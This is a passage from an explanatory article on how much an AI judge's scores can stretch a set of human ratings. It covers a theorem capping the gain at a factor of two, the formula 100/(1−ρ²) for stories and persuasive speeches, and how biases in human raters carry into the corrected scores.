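so 100 trusted labels become worth 160. If both were right 99% of the time, still without shared errors, the figure would be about 198. It approaches 200 but can't exceed it as long as the judge is no more accurate than the model, because the model would still be right in at least half of their disagreements. Shared errors make the judge less useful because it marks those wrong answers as right.

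The theorem matters most for new models, which are often better than the judges available to evaluate them. It doesn't rule out larger savings when the judge is more accurate than the model it evaluates, such as when a strong model grades a weak one's answers.

The limit of two does not carry over directly to stories or persuasive speeches. The theorem compares the judge's accuracy with that of the model it judges, but a story isn't a right or wrong answer, so the accuracy of the model that wrote it is undefined. A model can also be an excellent judge of stories even if it writes them poorly. If such a judge had a correlation of 0.9 with readers' ratings, it would make 100 ratings as informative as 526, which the theorem does not rule out.

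The general formula 100/(1 − ρ²) still applies, because it depends only on ρ, the judge's correlation with human responses, and doesn't require a right answer. To double the value of human ratings, a judge needs a correlation of 0.71, or about 85% accuracy on evenly split pairs. All the off-the-shelf judges on LitBench were well below that level.

Disagreement between people can also impose a lower ceiling than the theorem does. In Anthropic's persuasion data, even a judge that knew every argument's average effect would have a squared correlation of only about 0.2 with a single reader's change in view. With one reader per argument, it would make 100 readers worth at most

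100 / (1 − 0.2) = 125

Information about each reader, such as their starting view, might raise this ceiling.

### Errors in the human ratings

Correction makes the estimate match the judgments of the people who supplied the ratings, including their mistakes and biases. For the short stories collected by Ismayilzada and colleagues, an evaluation corrected with enough ratings from lay readers would rank the model stories above the human ones, while one corrected with enough ratings from experts would rank them below. Both corrections would be equally sound statistically, so the researcher has to decide whose judgment the evaluation should represent.

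Human raters can make errors that aren't differences in taste, and the correction carries those errors into the scores. If the raters know which stories a machine wrote and mark them down for it, the corrected scores will include that penalty. Hiding authorship from the judge won't help unless the researcher also hides it from the raters. If people skim long stories and reward them for looking thorough, the correction will restore a length bias that the developer may have worked to remove from the judge. Collecting more ratings from the same people would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce its bias.

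For persuasive text, the choice of human measure matters as much as the choice of raters. A campaign that wants to know a speech's effect would have to correct the judge's scores with measured changes in people's views instead of ratings. Those changes vary so much from person to person that the campaign would need a large human sample, and using the judge's scores could do little to reduce its size.
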